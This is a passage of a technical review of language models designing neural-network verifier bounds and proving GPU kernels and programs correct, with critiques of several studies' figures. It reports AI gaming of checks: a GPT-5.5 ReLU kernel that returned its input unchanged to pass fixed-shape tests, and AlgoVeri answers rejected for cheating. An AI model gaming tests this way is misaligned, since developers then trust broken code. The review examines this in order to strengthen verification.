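| HardSigmoid | 0.21–1.00 (6) | 0.36–1.00 (5) |
| HardSwish | 0.19–0.27 (2) | 0.12 (1) |
| GELU | 0.46–1.00 (10) | 0.60–1.00 (6) |
| ELU | 0.14 (1) | – |

For ReLU and HardTanh, the paper compares GPT-5's transformers with handcrafted ones. The scores are identical to four decimal places on all 28 networks, and on another eight ReLU networks in the DeepZ domain. Gu and colleagues explain that the two sets of transformers compute the same thing in different notation, so their scores had to be equal. The comparison shows that GPT-5 arrived at the known designs for these two operators, but it doesn't test how well GPT-5 designs bounds when no known design exists.

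The other operators would be more informative, but the tables list them as having no handcrafted transformer. This is wrong for HardSigmoid and HardSwish, because Singh and colleagues had already designed transformers for both. Running those transformers on the same networks would show whether the score of 0.12 for HardSwish comes from loose bounds or from a network that is hard to certify.

Without such a comparison, a score may depend as much on the network as on the transformer. HardSigmoid scores 0.21 and 0.23 on the two three-layer MNIST networks with standard training, but 1.00 on both nine-layer ones. Looseness normally accumulates with depth, so one would expect the deeper networks to score lower. Perhaps they learned very little. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, and precision is measured only on images the network classifies correctly. The networks'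 accuracy would show whether this happened, but the tables don't include it.

The test also seems to have used few images. The paper describes it as using the full test set with a batch size of 100, but every score in the tables equals a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. This would be very unlikely if each network had been tested on all 10,000 images, but would be expected from a single batch of 100. If only one batch was used, ELU's score of 0.14 means 14 images out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 22%.

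The published lower bound for ELU may explain its low score. On the interval [−0.1, −0.05], ELU stays between −0.095 and −0.049, but the lower line is −1, more than 0.9 too low. The tangent at the middle of the interval would also be sound and would stay within 0.0003 of the function. GPT-5's bound of −1 is tight only for very negative inputs, where ELU is close to −1. SAIL stops at the first sound transformer, so it does not search for a tighter bound such as the tangent.

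GELU's lower line is also loose on wide intervals. *LinSyn* (discussed below) illustrates how loose with an example for the related function Swish, x·σ(x). The sigmoid σ also rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, so the proof for GELU's lines also holds for Swish. Over the interval [−1.5, 5.5], a lower line's average height is its height at the midpoint, x = 2. The recipe that GPT-5 found for GELU would give the line 0.5x, which has a height of 1.0 there. The best possible line reaches about 1.75, while the line from the general-purpose tool AutoLiRPA, which bounds the sigmoid and the multiplication separately, is at −0.8. GPT-5's recipe would therefore give a tighter bound than automatic decomposition on this example, but one well short of the best line.

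### Why a high score is no evidence of soundness

Precision is the share of test images that a verifier certifies, whether or not the certificates are true. Suppose each transformer returned only the operator's value at the midpoint of the input interval. The verifier would then essentially run the network on the unaltered image. Since the test includes only images that the network classifies correctly, the verifier would certify all of them and score 1.00 without proving anything.

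Errors in real transformers often raise the score, because a bound that is too tight makes it easier to separate the correct label from the others. An unsound transformer can therefore outscore a sound one, so the score of 1.00 on five of the sixteen GELU networks does not show that GELU's numerical bounds are sound.

Attacking the certified images is a fairer test, because one successful attack shows that a certificate is wrong. With changes this small, though, most attacks would fail even if many bounds were wrong. Running the network on some permitted images and comparing every neuron's value with its claimed bounds is a far more sensitive test. If a program used the published GELU bounds, this test would reveal the error even on the unaltered image, because the claimed output interval is empty wherever a neuron's input interval has positive width and lies entirely below −0.75.

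### Checking curved functions by machine

These functions can be checked automatically despite Z3's limits. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, automated both the design and the check without a language model. Their tool needs only the definition of an activation function and an input interval. It samples the function, uses linear programming to find tight candidate bounding lines, and shifts them by an estimate of the remaining error. Then dReal, a solver that accepts exponentials and similar functions, verifies the lines, and the tool adjusts them if necessary. This typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. Paulsen and Wang report final output bounds often two to five times tighter than AutoLiRPA's.

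These guarantees are only local, because *LinSyn* proves its linear bounds for one interval and must repeat the work for each neuron and image. At a hundredth of a second per neuron, a network with 1,800 activation neurons takes 18 seconds per image. A user who needs only a few proofs may accept that delay, and would not need an expert or a language model to design the bounds.

Using dReal to prove a transformer sound for all intervals is harder. The solver divides the input space into boxes and discards those that cannot contain a violation, so the space must be bounded and very large inputs must be handled separately. It also works with a small tolerance, so when a sound line touches the graph, as 0.5x touches GELU at zero, it reports a possible violation there. Lowering the line by a millionth would solve this. Chords are a bigger problem because they touch the graph at both ends of every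 interval.

Simple interval arithmetic can do some of this checking. Suppose the aim is to prove a lower limit for GELU, x·Φ(x), between −3 and 0. On any piece [a, b] of this range, GELU is at least a·Φ(b). Taking the whole range as one piece gives −3 · ½ = −1.5, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Cutting the range into 300 pieces of width 0.01 gives a limit for each, and the lowest is about −0.1722, close to the true minimum. A program that does this and rounds each result downwards proves that GELU never falls below −0.173 between −3 and 0.

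Even Z3 could check the GELU transformer if someone removed Φ from the problem. Let a, b and c stand for Φ(l), Φ(x) and Φ(u). The claim about the chord becomes

(u − l)·x·b ≤ (u − x)·l·a + (x − l)·u·c,

which contains only multiplication, addition and subtraction. The solver needs to know just that l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ 1. If the claim holds for all such numbers, it holds for the real Φ. The claim that GELU(l) is a lower bound becomes l·a ≤ x·b, and here a solver would find violations, such as l = −3, x = −1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.2. These values of a and b are not the true ones, so a program would have to evaluate GELU at −3 and −1 to confirm the counterexample. It would find −0.004 and −0.159, and the error in the caption would come to light.

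A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a written proof, is the most general option. Gu and colleagues mention two, Lean and Rocq, as possible replacements for ProveSound. The argument for GELU's lines takes only a few steps, so it should also be short in a proof assistant. A language model could write the proof, since the proof assistant would reject an incorrect one.

With any method, the proof covers only the function entered. Two versions of GELU are in use. SAIL's paper defines it with the error function (the integral behind the normal distribution), while Paulsen and Wang use a tanh approximation, which they say OpenAI's GPT used. At x = −3, the exact version gives −0.00405 and the approximation −0.00364. The linear bounds in SAIL's caption hold for both because the proof uses only properties that the two share. A tighter bound could easily be sound for one and unsound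 for the other.

### From real numbers to computer arithmetic

All these proofs treat numbers as exact, but the verifier that applies the transformer usually uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits.

Rounding can make a verifier's upper bound too low even when its formula is correct. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to exactly 1. Suppose an affine layer adds 2,048 terms, one of them at most 1 and the others at most 0.00000001 each. The true upper bound of the sum is about 1.00002. A verifier that starts with the largest term and adds the others one at a time gets 1, because every addition rounds back to 1. If it adds the small terms first, it gets about 1.00002.

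Verifiers can prevent this by rounding outwards, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This loosens the bounds very slightly but keeps them sound. Curved functions need extra caution because the library routines that compute exponentials and error functions may be off in the last digit. A verifier that uses GELU(u) as an upper bound has to add at least the routine's largest possible error to the computed value.

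Outward rounding makes the bounds valid for the network as a mathematical function, but the network also runs in floating-point arithmetic. Its neurons add up the same terms, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from the verifier or from another processor. The same neuron could then produce 1 on one machine and 1.00002 on another. If two labels' scores are closer together than these errors, the network may change its answer on an image for which the exact proof is correct. (Proofs about GPU kernels have to deal with the same rounding.)

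A large margin gives some protection against rounding error. If a verifier proves that the correct label leads by at least 0.5, and a separate analysis shows that rounding can change that lead by at most 0.001, the correct label still leads on any machine the analysis covers. A verifier can also add each layer's worst rounding error to that layer's bounds. Both methods require knowing how the deployed program orders and rounds its operations, which a ConstraintFlow transformer does not record.

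## Proofs about GPU kernels written by newer models

A proof about a network carries over to the deployed program only if the program's GPU kernels compute what the network's description specifies. Language models now write many of these kernels, often in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. Four studies published between November 2025 and November 2026 had models write proofs about GPU kernels, or the annotations that a program verifier needs to find a proof. The later studies used newer models, and the researchers also varied how much expert knowledge they put in the prompt.

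### What finite tests miss

Developers normally test a generated kernel by running it on some inputs and comparing its output with PyTorch's. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs for which models try to write faster kernels, drew its test inputs at random between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that exploited this. If the input had the same shape as in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct for ReLU as long as no value is negative. The kernel passed, with a measured speedup of 374 times.

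Zhang and colleagues added tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, which affected the results on 14% of the problems. They kept the shapes fixed because tuning a kernel for one shape is a legitimate optimisation, but some bugs only appear on other shapes. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) inserted typical model mistakes into nine kernels. Tests with a fixed shape and number format accept these kernels as correct, while broader random tests caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. But varying the shape would not have exposed GPT-5.5's trick, because that kernel computes ReLU correctly on every other shape.

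Tests are even worse at catching data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location that another is using, because the outcome depends on timing.

### ProofWright

VerCors can rule out races and illegal memory accesses for every input that satisfies a kernel's precondition. In a simple kernel for the matrix product C = AB, each thread computes one element of C. The annotations can let every thread read A and B, but let each thread write only its own element of C, and only if its row and column numbers lie inside the matrix. The annotations must also include the array sizes and the range of the loop counter. If threads wait for each other at a barrier, the annotations must specify how permissions are transferred between threads there. VerCors translates the kernel and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, the solver that ProveSound uses.

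A precondition that is too strict can make such a proof worthless. If no input satisfies it, VerCors will accept any kernel, because there is no case in which the kernel could fail. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore told the agent in ProofWright to look for the weakest precondition that makes a kernel safe. They checked that the preconditions it found were not trivially impossible to satisfy, but did not check whether they were the weakest.

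The agent worked on 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for KernelBench's single-operator problems. VerCors accepted its annotations for 74 of them, and the process took about three minutes per kernel. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute 17 of the 26 failures to the solver, which can fail on a correct program after an insignificant change. One of these kernels added up several products in each pass of a loop. Every memory access was legal, but VerCors accepted the kernel only when the researchers deleted the last two products. With those products restored, it accepted the kernel after the researchers limited which facts the solver could use at that point.

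The agent's prompt contained two documents. The first, a knowledge base of about 12,000 words, included a shortened VerCors manual, hand-annotated kernels, and failed attempts, each with the error message and an expert's explanation of the fix. The model wrote the second, an annotation guide, by generalising from ten hand-annotated kernels. It added new strategies after successful proofs, and people reviewed the additions. Chatterjee and colleagues also tested the agent without these documents.

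| Prompt contents | Kernels verified, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither document | 0 |
| Knowledge base only | 0 |
| Knowledge base and the ten annotated kernels | 13 |
| Knowledge base and annotation guide | 74 |

Without either document, the agent's first annotations had syntax errors. After it fixed them, the annotations contained little more than the condition that pointers are not null. With the knowledge base, it wrote reasonable annotations for some simple kernels but left out conditions that the proof needed. For example, it required a block to have more than 0 threads along one dimension when the proof needed exactly 32. Chatterjee and colleagues think the models' training data contained too little VerCors code, since little of it is public.

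The quality of the guide's advice probably explains only part of the jump from 13 to 74. The guide could grow as the agent worked through the benchmark, so later kernels benefited from earlier successes. In the other settings, the agent started each kernel with the same prompt and kept rediscovering the same patterns.

ProofWright also tried to prove that a kernel computes the same function as the PyTorch program, and succeeded for 14 of the 100 kernels. All 14 were simple kernels in which each thread computes one output. A fixed program translates the PyTorch code into the proof assistant Rocq. The agent then writes its own Rocq description of the kernel, proves that the two descriptions agree, and converts the result into a VerCors postcondition. No program checks this last conversion, so the researchers compared the postconditions with the Rocq versions by hand.

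Their published ReLU example contains a mistake of this kind. The Rocq proof is about (x + |x|)/2, which equals ReLU, but the postcondition has x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. The printed kernel uses the same formula as the postcondition, so VerCors would accept it even though it is wrong for every input except 0. The parentheses may be missing only in the printed version, but the example still shows why a proof needs a trustworthy specification. Testing the kernel with a single positive number would have revealed the error.

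### Equivalence proofs in Lean

ProofWright relied on the model to describe the kernel, but Browne and colleagues used fixed programs to translate both the PyTorch code and the kernel. One program converts the PyTorch code into Lean using TorchLean, a library of precisely defined network operations described in *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). The same TorchLean definition can apply to real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so a kernel proof and a robustness proof could use the same description of a network. TorchLean can run CUDA kernels but does not verify them.

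The other program converts a CUDA kernel into a Lean program that runs the threads one after another. This gives the right result only if the threads don't interfere with each other, so the Lean proof assumes that the kernel has no races. VerCors checks that assumption separately, and a kernel counts as verified only if it has the Lean proof and passes the VerCors check.

In each round, the model writes a kernel with VerCors annotations, and the SMT solver cvc5 tries to prove equivalence. If the solver fails, a second agent running on the same model has 300 seconds to finish the proof in Lean or explain why the kernel is wrong. This agent can save lemmas, which are small proved facts, for later rounds on the same problem. VerCors then checks the kernel's safety, and any errors from either check go into the next prompt. Work on a problem ends when a kernel passes both checks or after five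 rounds, not counting rounds in which the translator cannot read the kernel.

Browne and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 30 KernelBench problems that their translators can handle. The table gives the number of problems each model passed.

| Type of problem | Number | Opus 5: equivalence | Opus 5: safety | Opus 5: both | GPT-5.6: equivalence | GPT-5.6: safety | GPT-5.6: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
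| Activation functions | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix products | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Matrix products with further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 23 | 11 |

According to the paper's text, both models passed the safety check on the same 23 problems. The counts by type show that this is wrong, since GPT-5.6 passed more problems in both groups of matrix products and Opus 5 passed more on softmax and norms. The two models can have passed at most 21 of the same problems.

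The counts also show that a model could lose one property while repairing the other. GPT-5.6 passed the equivalence check on all eight matrix products and the safety check on six, but it passed both with the same kernel on only four. On the other two of those six, it passed each check only with different kernels. Opus 5 lost one problem in the last group in this way.

Opus 5's lead on equivalence has two possible causes. In their main analysis, Browne and colleagues attribute the lead to GPT-5.6 writing kernels that did not match the reference. In an appendix, they write that much of the gap on norms and matrix products with further steps came from GPT-5.6 running out of time to prove standard facts, such as that writing one more element of an array leaves the earlier elements correct. The agents proved this fact again in more than 50 of the 60 attempts at a problem, because the store of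 lemmas started empty each time. A kernel may be correct even if the model cannot prove it within 300 seconds, so the 18 successes partly reflect how fast GPT-5.6 writes proofs.

Browne and colleagues ran only one campaign per model, and agents vary a lot from run to run. They caution that their results describe these runs and are not a controlled comparison.

### Negative zero and NaN

Browne and colleagues' proofs cover every 32-bit floating-point input, including special values that tests rarely contain. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0, which count as equal in comparisons. On a problem that ends with a ReLU, Opus 5 spent its first three rounds on kernels that replace a value with +0 if it is less than zero and otherwise keep it. Since −0 is not less than zero, these kernels return −0, while the reference returns +0. The equivalence check failed, and the feedback identified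 −0 as the cause.

Opus 5 then tried replacing every value less than or equal to zero. This version is correct, but it also failed because the solver could not match it to the reference's formula. The version that passed leaves positive values unchanged, turns negative values and both zeros into +0, and separately handles NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point result of undefined operations such as 0/0.

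The feedback had revealed a real but small difference. An ordinary comparison treats −0 and +0 as equal, so the difference matters only if later code uses the sign of zero, for example by dividing by that zero. A proof over real numbers would not have shown it, because real numbers have only one zero.

GPT-5.6 never fixed a similar problem in softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities. Softmax first finds the largest number and subtracts it from every number in the row, so that the exponentials don't overflow. GPT-5.6 found the maximum with `fmaxf`, a CUDA function that ignores NaN, but the reference's maximum becomes NaN if any number in the row is NaN. GPT-5.6 used `fmaxf` in all five rounds and failed the equivalence check each time. Opus 5 computed the maximum the reference's way from the start and explained in a comment why `fmaxf` would be wrong.

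It is less clear that GPT-5.6's choice would change softmax's final output. In a standard softmax, a NaN in the row makes one exponential NaN, which makes the sum and then every output NaN, whichever maximum the kernel uses. The Lean proof cannot use this argument because Browne and colleagues let the exponential be any function, to avoid assuming anything about how the hardware rounds exponentials. This makes the proofs more general, but it also means that a rejected kernel may agree with the reference in practice.

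Undefined symbols can also reveal real substitutions of one function for another. For ELU, GPT-5.6 used `__expf`, a faster and less accurate version of CUDA's exponential `expf`. The translator gives the two functions different symbols, so the proof failed, and GPT-5.6 switched to `expf` in the next round.

### Several models proving the same kernels

In Browne and colleagues' study, each model wrote its own kernels, which makes it hard to separate skill at writing kernels from skill at proving them correct. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving every model the same kernels. LARK is also based on Lean, but it uses Lean instead of VerCors to prove race freedom. An agent first groups the kernel's instructions into larger steps, and Lean checks that the grouping has not changed the program. Agents then prove that these steps compute the same result as the PyTorch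 code.

Four models tried to verify twelve single-operator kernels in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia's processors. GLM 5.3 verified ten, GLM 5.3 Flash seven, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna three each. Of five harder kernels that combine several operations, Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five and GLM 5.3 only one. The models differed widely on identical kernels, which supports the explanation in Browne and colleagues' appendix that proof-writing accounts for much of the gap. Every failed proof ran out of rounds or money. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each PTX kernel it verified.

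LARK's proofs use exact numbers, so they would not detect the difference between −0 and +0. But exact arithmetic helps with fast kernels, which often split a long sum among many threads and so round it differently from the reference. Browne and colleagues' specification fixes the order of the additions, so a kernel that adds in another order would generally fail. LARK can accept such a kernel, and Zhang and colleagues leave the rounding error to ordinary tests.

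LARK also verified nine of ten kernels taken from widely used software and slightly rewritten. It rejected the tenth, a softmax from the language-model training program llm.c, because it rejects every kernel with a data race, and in this one a thread reads a value while another thread may be writing it. The kernel then discards the value, so the race cannot affect the output and comparing outputs would not reveal it.

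### KernelArmor

At the time of the ProofWright study, VerCors did not support many of the features that make modern kernels fast, such as instructions for tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as ProofWright, extended VerCors to cover many of these features and had GPT-6 Astra write the annotations. KernelArmor proves only safety, not equivalence. Before each check, it removes the annotations and compares the remaining code with the original byte for byte, so the model cannot pass by changing the program.

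The researchers ran it on 740 instances containing 1,370 kernels. An instance is one implementation of a task and may include several kernels.

| Collection | Instances | Proved safe | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
| SOL-ExecBench | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Optimized CUDA | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 740 | 84 (11.4%) | 582 (78.6%) | 74 (10.0%) |

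KernelArmor gives an input that triggers each potential bug, but some of these inputs are extreme, so the 78.6% is not the share of implementations that fail in normal use. More than half of the findings are integer overflows. One pooling kernel, for example, multiplies an image's index by the number of channels in 32-bit arithmetic. With index 65,536 and 32,768 channels, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. That input would contain more than two billion numbers even if each image were a single pixel.

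Another 30% of the findings are misaligned accesses, where a kernel loads several numbers at once from an address that isn't properly aligned for that load. This can happen on small inputs, for example when a program passes the kernel a slice of a larger array. Whether such a case is a bug depends on which inputs the kernel is specified to accept. A developer could fix the code or add a check that rejects the input.

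Results on earlier collections of known bugs suggest that the tool is good at finding real errors. It detected all 56 memory errors in one collection, and in another it detected all 14 races between threads of the same kernel. It raised no false alarms on four race-free programs, but four programs are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

Of the 100 kernels from the ProofWright study, KernelArmor proved 89 safe and reported potential overflows in another ten. ProofWright had proved 74 safe. KernelArmor used a different model and a different verifier, so the improvement cannot be credited to GPT-6 Astra alone.

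### Checking kernels while a model optimises them

KernelArmor had its clearest success in a loop where Claude Opus 4.8 tried to speed up PyTorch operators. Chatterjee and colleagues ran seven attempts with KernelArmor and seven without on each of 11 KernelBench tasks, and each attempt lasted eight rounds. With KernelArmor, a new kernel could replace the current best only if it passed the safety check, and Opus 4.8 received an explanation whenever a kernel failed.

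All 77 attempts with KernelArmor ended in a verified kernel. Without it, only 12 of 77 did, and 11 of those were for ReLU or GELU. The verified kernels were on average 1% slower than the others. KernelArmor rejected one kernel that was 6.4 times as fast as PyTorch because a product could overflow for very large batches. Opus 4.8 fixed this in the next round and kept the overall design.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from KernelArmor's feedback. The prompt for the checked attempts also included an instruction to write kernels that are safe on every input the surrounding code accepts, which the other prompt apparently lacked. Opus 4.8 might have finished some unchecked attempts with safe kernels if it had received the same instruction.

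Filtering kernels after the search worked less well than checking them during it. Of the 77 unchecked attempts, 46 produced no verifiable kernels. Many of the kernels that remained after filtering were slow early versions. For one normalisation task, the remaining kernels were 1.74 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 8.3 times in the checked attempts.

The feedback also had to tell the model what the verifier could check. In early trials, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that KernelArmor could not check calls to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, so it stopped using the library. Its kernels for two matrix tasks were 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch. After the researchers added one sentence about the verifier to the prompt, the same model's kernels were about 21.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

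A single KernelArmor check took a median of 12 minutes, and the median attempt spent almost an hour and a half on checks. The loop still relied on tests to decide whether a kernel computed the right function. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU, which returns its input unchanged, could pass a safety check and those tests. Ruling out such a kernel for all inputs would take an equivalence proof like those in Lean.

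### How much prepared knowledge the models need

The three studies that used VerCors differed in how much they taught the model about it. ProofWright's agent received a knowledge base and an annotation guide, and it verified nothing without them. Browne and colleagues gave their models only minimal advice, speculating that newer models had probably seen the relevant material in training. Both models still passed the safety check on 23 of 30 problems, or 77%, close to ProofWright's 74%.

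This suggests that newer models are much better at using VerCors, but the tasks were not equally hard. ProofWright had to annotate existing kernels, whereas Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 wrote their own, so after a failure they could switch to a design that was easier to verify. Browne and colleagues also did not test their models with a knowledge base, which might have helped with the matrix products, where most of the safety failures occurred.

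KernelArmor's developers went back to supplying a document, in this case a handbook of annotation patterns, examples and repair strategies. They tested it on six randomly chosen cases, with a limit of 16 turns per case. The table gives the outcome and number of turns for each.

| Case | With handbook | Without handbook |
|---|---|---|
| LatentKV | Potential bug, 3 | No result, 16 |
| RMSNorm | Potential bug, 7 | Potential bug, 8 |
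| Triangular matrix product | Potential bug, 3 | No result, 16 |
| Irregular matrix product | Verified, 6 | Verified, 12 |
| Matrix product with a long inner dimension | Verified, 7 | Potential bug, 13 |
| Position of the smallest value | Verified, 7 | Verified, 8 |

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the handbook is essential for both convergence and correctness. The evidence for faster convergence is fairly good for such a small test, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer turns with the handbook in all six cases, with a total of 33 turns compared with 73 without it. The evidence on correctness is much weaker, because the model verified three cases with the handbook and two without it.

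That difference comes from a single matrix product, which KernelArmor proved safe in one setting and flagged as a potential bug in the other. The code was the same, so one of the results may be wrong. Both could also be right if the annotations in the successful run set preconditions that excluded the input that caused the failure in the other.

Without its handbook, GPT-6 Astra still reached a result in four of the six cases, whereas ProofWright's older agent had verified none of 100 kernels without its documents. The handbook therefore seems to save a newer model time but not to be essential. KernelArmor's developers also had another reason to supply a handbook, one that did not apply to Browne and colleagues. They had just added features to VerCors, and GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have seen examples of those features in training.

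## Verified-code benchmarks across model generations

The kernel studies used different models, tools and tasks, so their scores don't show how quickly models improve at one kind of proof. Measuring that would require testing successive models on the same benchmark, and there seems to be no such benchmark for machine-learning systems. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with 20 earlier ones for code generation and verification, none of which is about neural-network verifiers or GPU kernels. There is a longer record of scores for ordinary programs that sort, search or do arithmetic.

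### DafnyBench from 2024 to 2026

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that, like VerCors, relies on an SMT solver. *DafnyBench* (2024) consists of 782 verified Dafny programs with their loop invariants and assertions removed. A model gets the code and its specification and must add enough annotations for the proof to succeed. ProofWright's agent did a similar task for kernels. In the original test, the model receives the verifier's error messages after a failed attempt.

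*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) then ran 2026 models on the same programs, both with a single attempt and with a repair loop of up to 20 rounds.

| Model | Year of test | Error messages returned | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | yes | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | yes | 72.0% (of 768) |
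| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | yes | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2026 | no, one attempt | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2026 | yes | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | no, one attempt | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | yes | 92.7% |

The best score rose by 21 points in a little over a year and by only 3.5 points after that. (Breen and colleagues give their lead as 6.5 points, but their comparison leaves out Opus 4.1.) With one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude 3 Opus did with error messages two years earlier. GPT-5.5's 54.6% is lower than the 2024 score, but the models had different numbers of attempts, so the difference doesn't show that models got worse.

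The programs came from public GitHub repositories, so newer models may have seen the missing annotations in training. Some specifications also closely resemble the code, which makes the proof easier.

### Writing the program and the proof together

Bursuc and colleagues' own benchmark requires more of the model, which gets a formal specification and has to write both the program and its proof in Dafny, Lean, or Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Each of nine models had five attempts per task, or ten on one especially hard set, and received the error messages between attempts.

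| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column, and no single model reached them. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs for these specifications were valid, but for a different task from the one intended.

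Scores fall again on harder tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, such as insertion into a red-black tree. With 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The Dafny verifier accepted 55.8% of its answers, but the 40.3% excludes those that a second language model rejected for cheating or for using a simpler algorithm than the task required.

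### Lean and Rust: from a few percent to nearly everything

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests language models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 Lean tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them but proved only 4.9% in one attempt. The best proof result with compiler messages was 20.1%, after 64 rounds. By the end of 2025, as Zhao and colleagues note, Harmonic had reported 96.8% for its theorem prover, Aristotle. Aristotle is a specialised system, so the jump only partly reflects progress in general-purpose models. Harmonic also found errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications.

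General-purpose models have improved a great deal on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems. *WybeCoder* (2026) lists a baseline of 8.7% for an agent running Claude 3.7 and reports 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with 16 agents of up to 32 turns each. But the later test had a much larger budget, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that it used a translated version of the problems.

The newest results are for VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 did best, writing correct code for 97.51% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.16% and valid Verus proofs for 13.82%. It got all three right for 6.76%.

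Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 had proofs for every problem. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the programs and specifications into Lean with their own tool and had agents write the proofs. The run took about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, though the model may still have needed feedback for them. The agents could run Lean without limit between official checks, and they did most of their revision there.

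Serbanuta and colleagues also tried Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 36% of them at the first attempt and 98% in the end. Even the first figure is well above GPT-5.5's 13.82% on the whole benchmark. The reference proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 could have been trained on some of them. That would explain less of its success in Lean, where it could not simply copy the published Verus proofs.

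The study's clearest comparison of generations is between two small Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts at ten of the theorems, while Haiku 5.5 proved eight of them at the lowest reasoning-effort setting and all ten at every higher setting. Effort can matter as much as generation, since GPT-6 Luna proved none of the ten at the two lowest settings and eight at the two highest. The software around the model also matters. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 of 100 Lean tasks when the system ran on one coding agent and 67 when it ran on another.

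### Error messages against fresh attempts

A repair loop gives a model both information about its mistakes and another attempt. To measure how much the information helps, researchers have to compare the loop with the same number of fresh attempts at the original prompt.

Zhao and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model stopped improving after about three rounds of repair, and repair did no better than fresh attempts when both generated the same number of answers. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving, and its Dafny score nearly tripled over the 15 rounds. They conclude that strong models can use feedback but current open models can't. However, they describe the comparison with fresh attempts only for GPT-OSS-120B, so fresh attempts might have produced some of Gemini's gain too.

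Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on 14 models in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*. Each model had 32 independent attempts at each theorem and, separately, up to 32 attempts in which it saw its last failed proof and Lean's response. The theorems were 50 competition problems from miniF2F and 50 theorems from miniCTX, where a proof depends on definitions and lemmas from a larger project. The table gives the change in percentage points when the model received feedback.

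| Model | miniF2F | miniCTX |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +8 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | −8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +6 | −22 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −8 | −12 |
| Average of all 14 | +7.7 | −1.4 |

The paper's conclusion that refinement "consistently outperforms" independent attempts doesn't fit the last column. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two best models overall, yet on miniCTX feedback helped one and apparently hurt the other. Each point in the table represents half a problem, and Klingner and colleagues ran refinement only once per model, so differences of a few points mean little. The 22-point changes, 11 problems each, are harder to attribute to chance.

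Feedback had a much larger effect on harder mathematics. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude and Gemini models on 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Without feedback, each model solved around 5% of the problems within 20 independent attempts. All the models improved when used in a simple agent with compiler messages, notes on earlier failures and a search tool. With this agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. A separate test added these parts one by one to Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the compiler messages contributed most.

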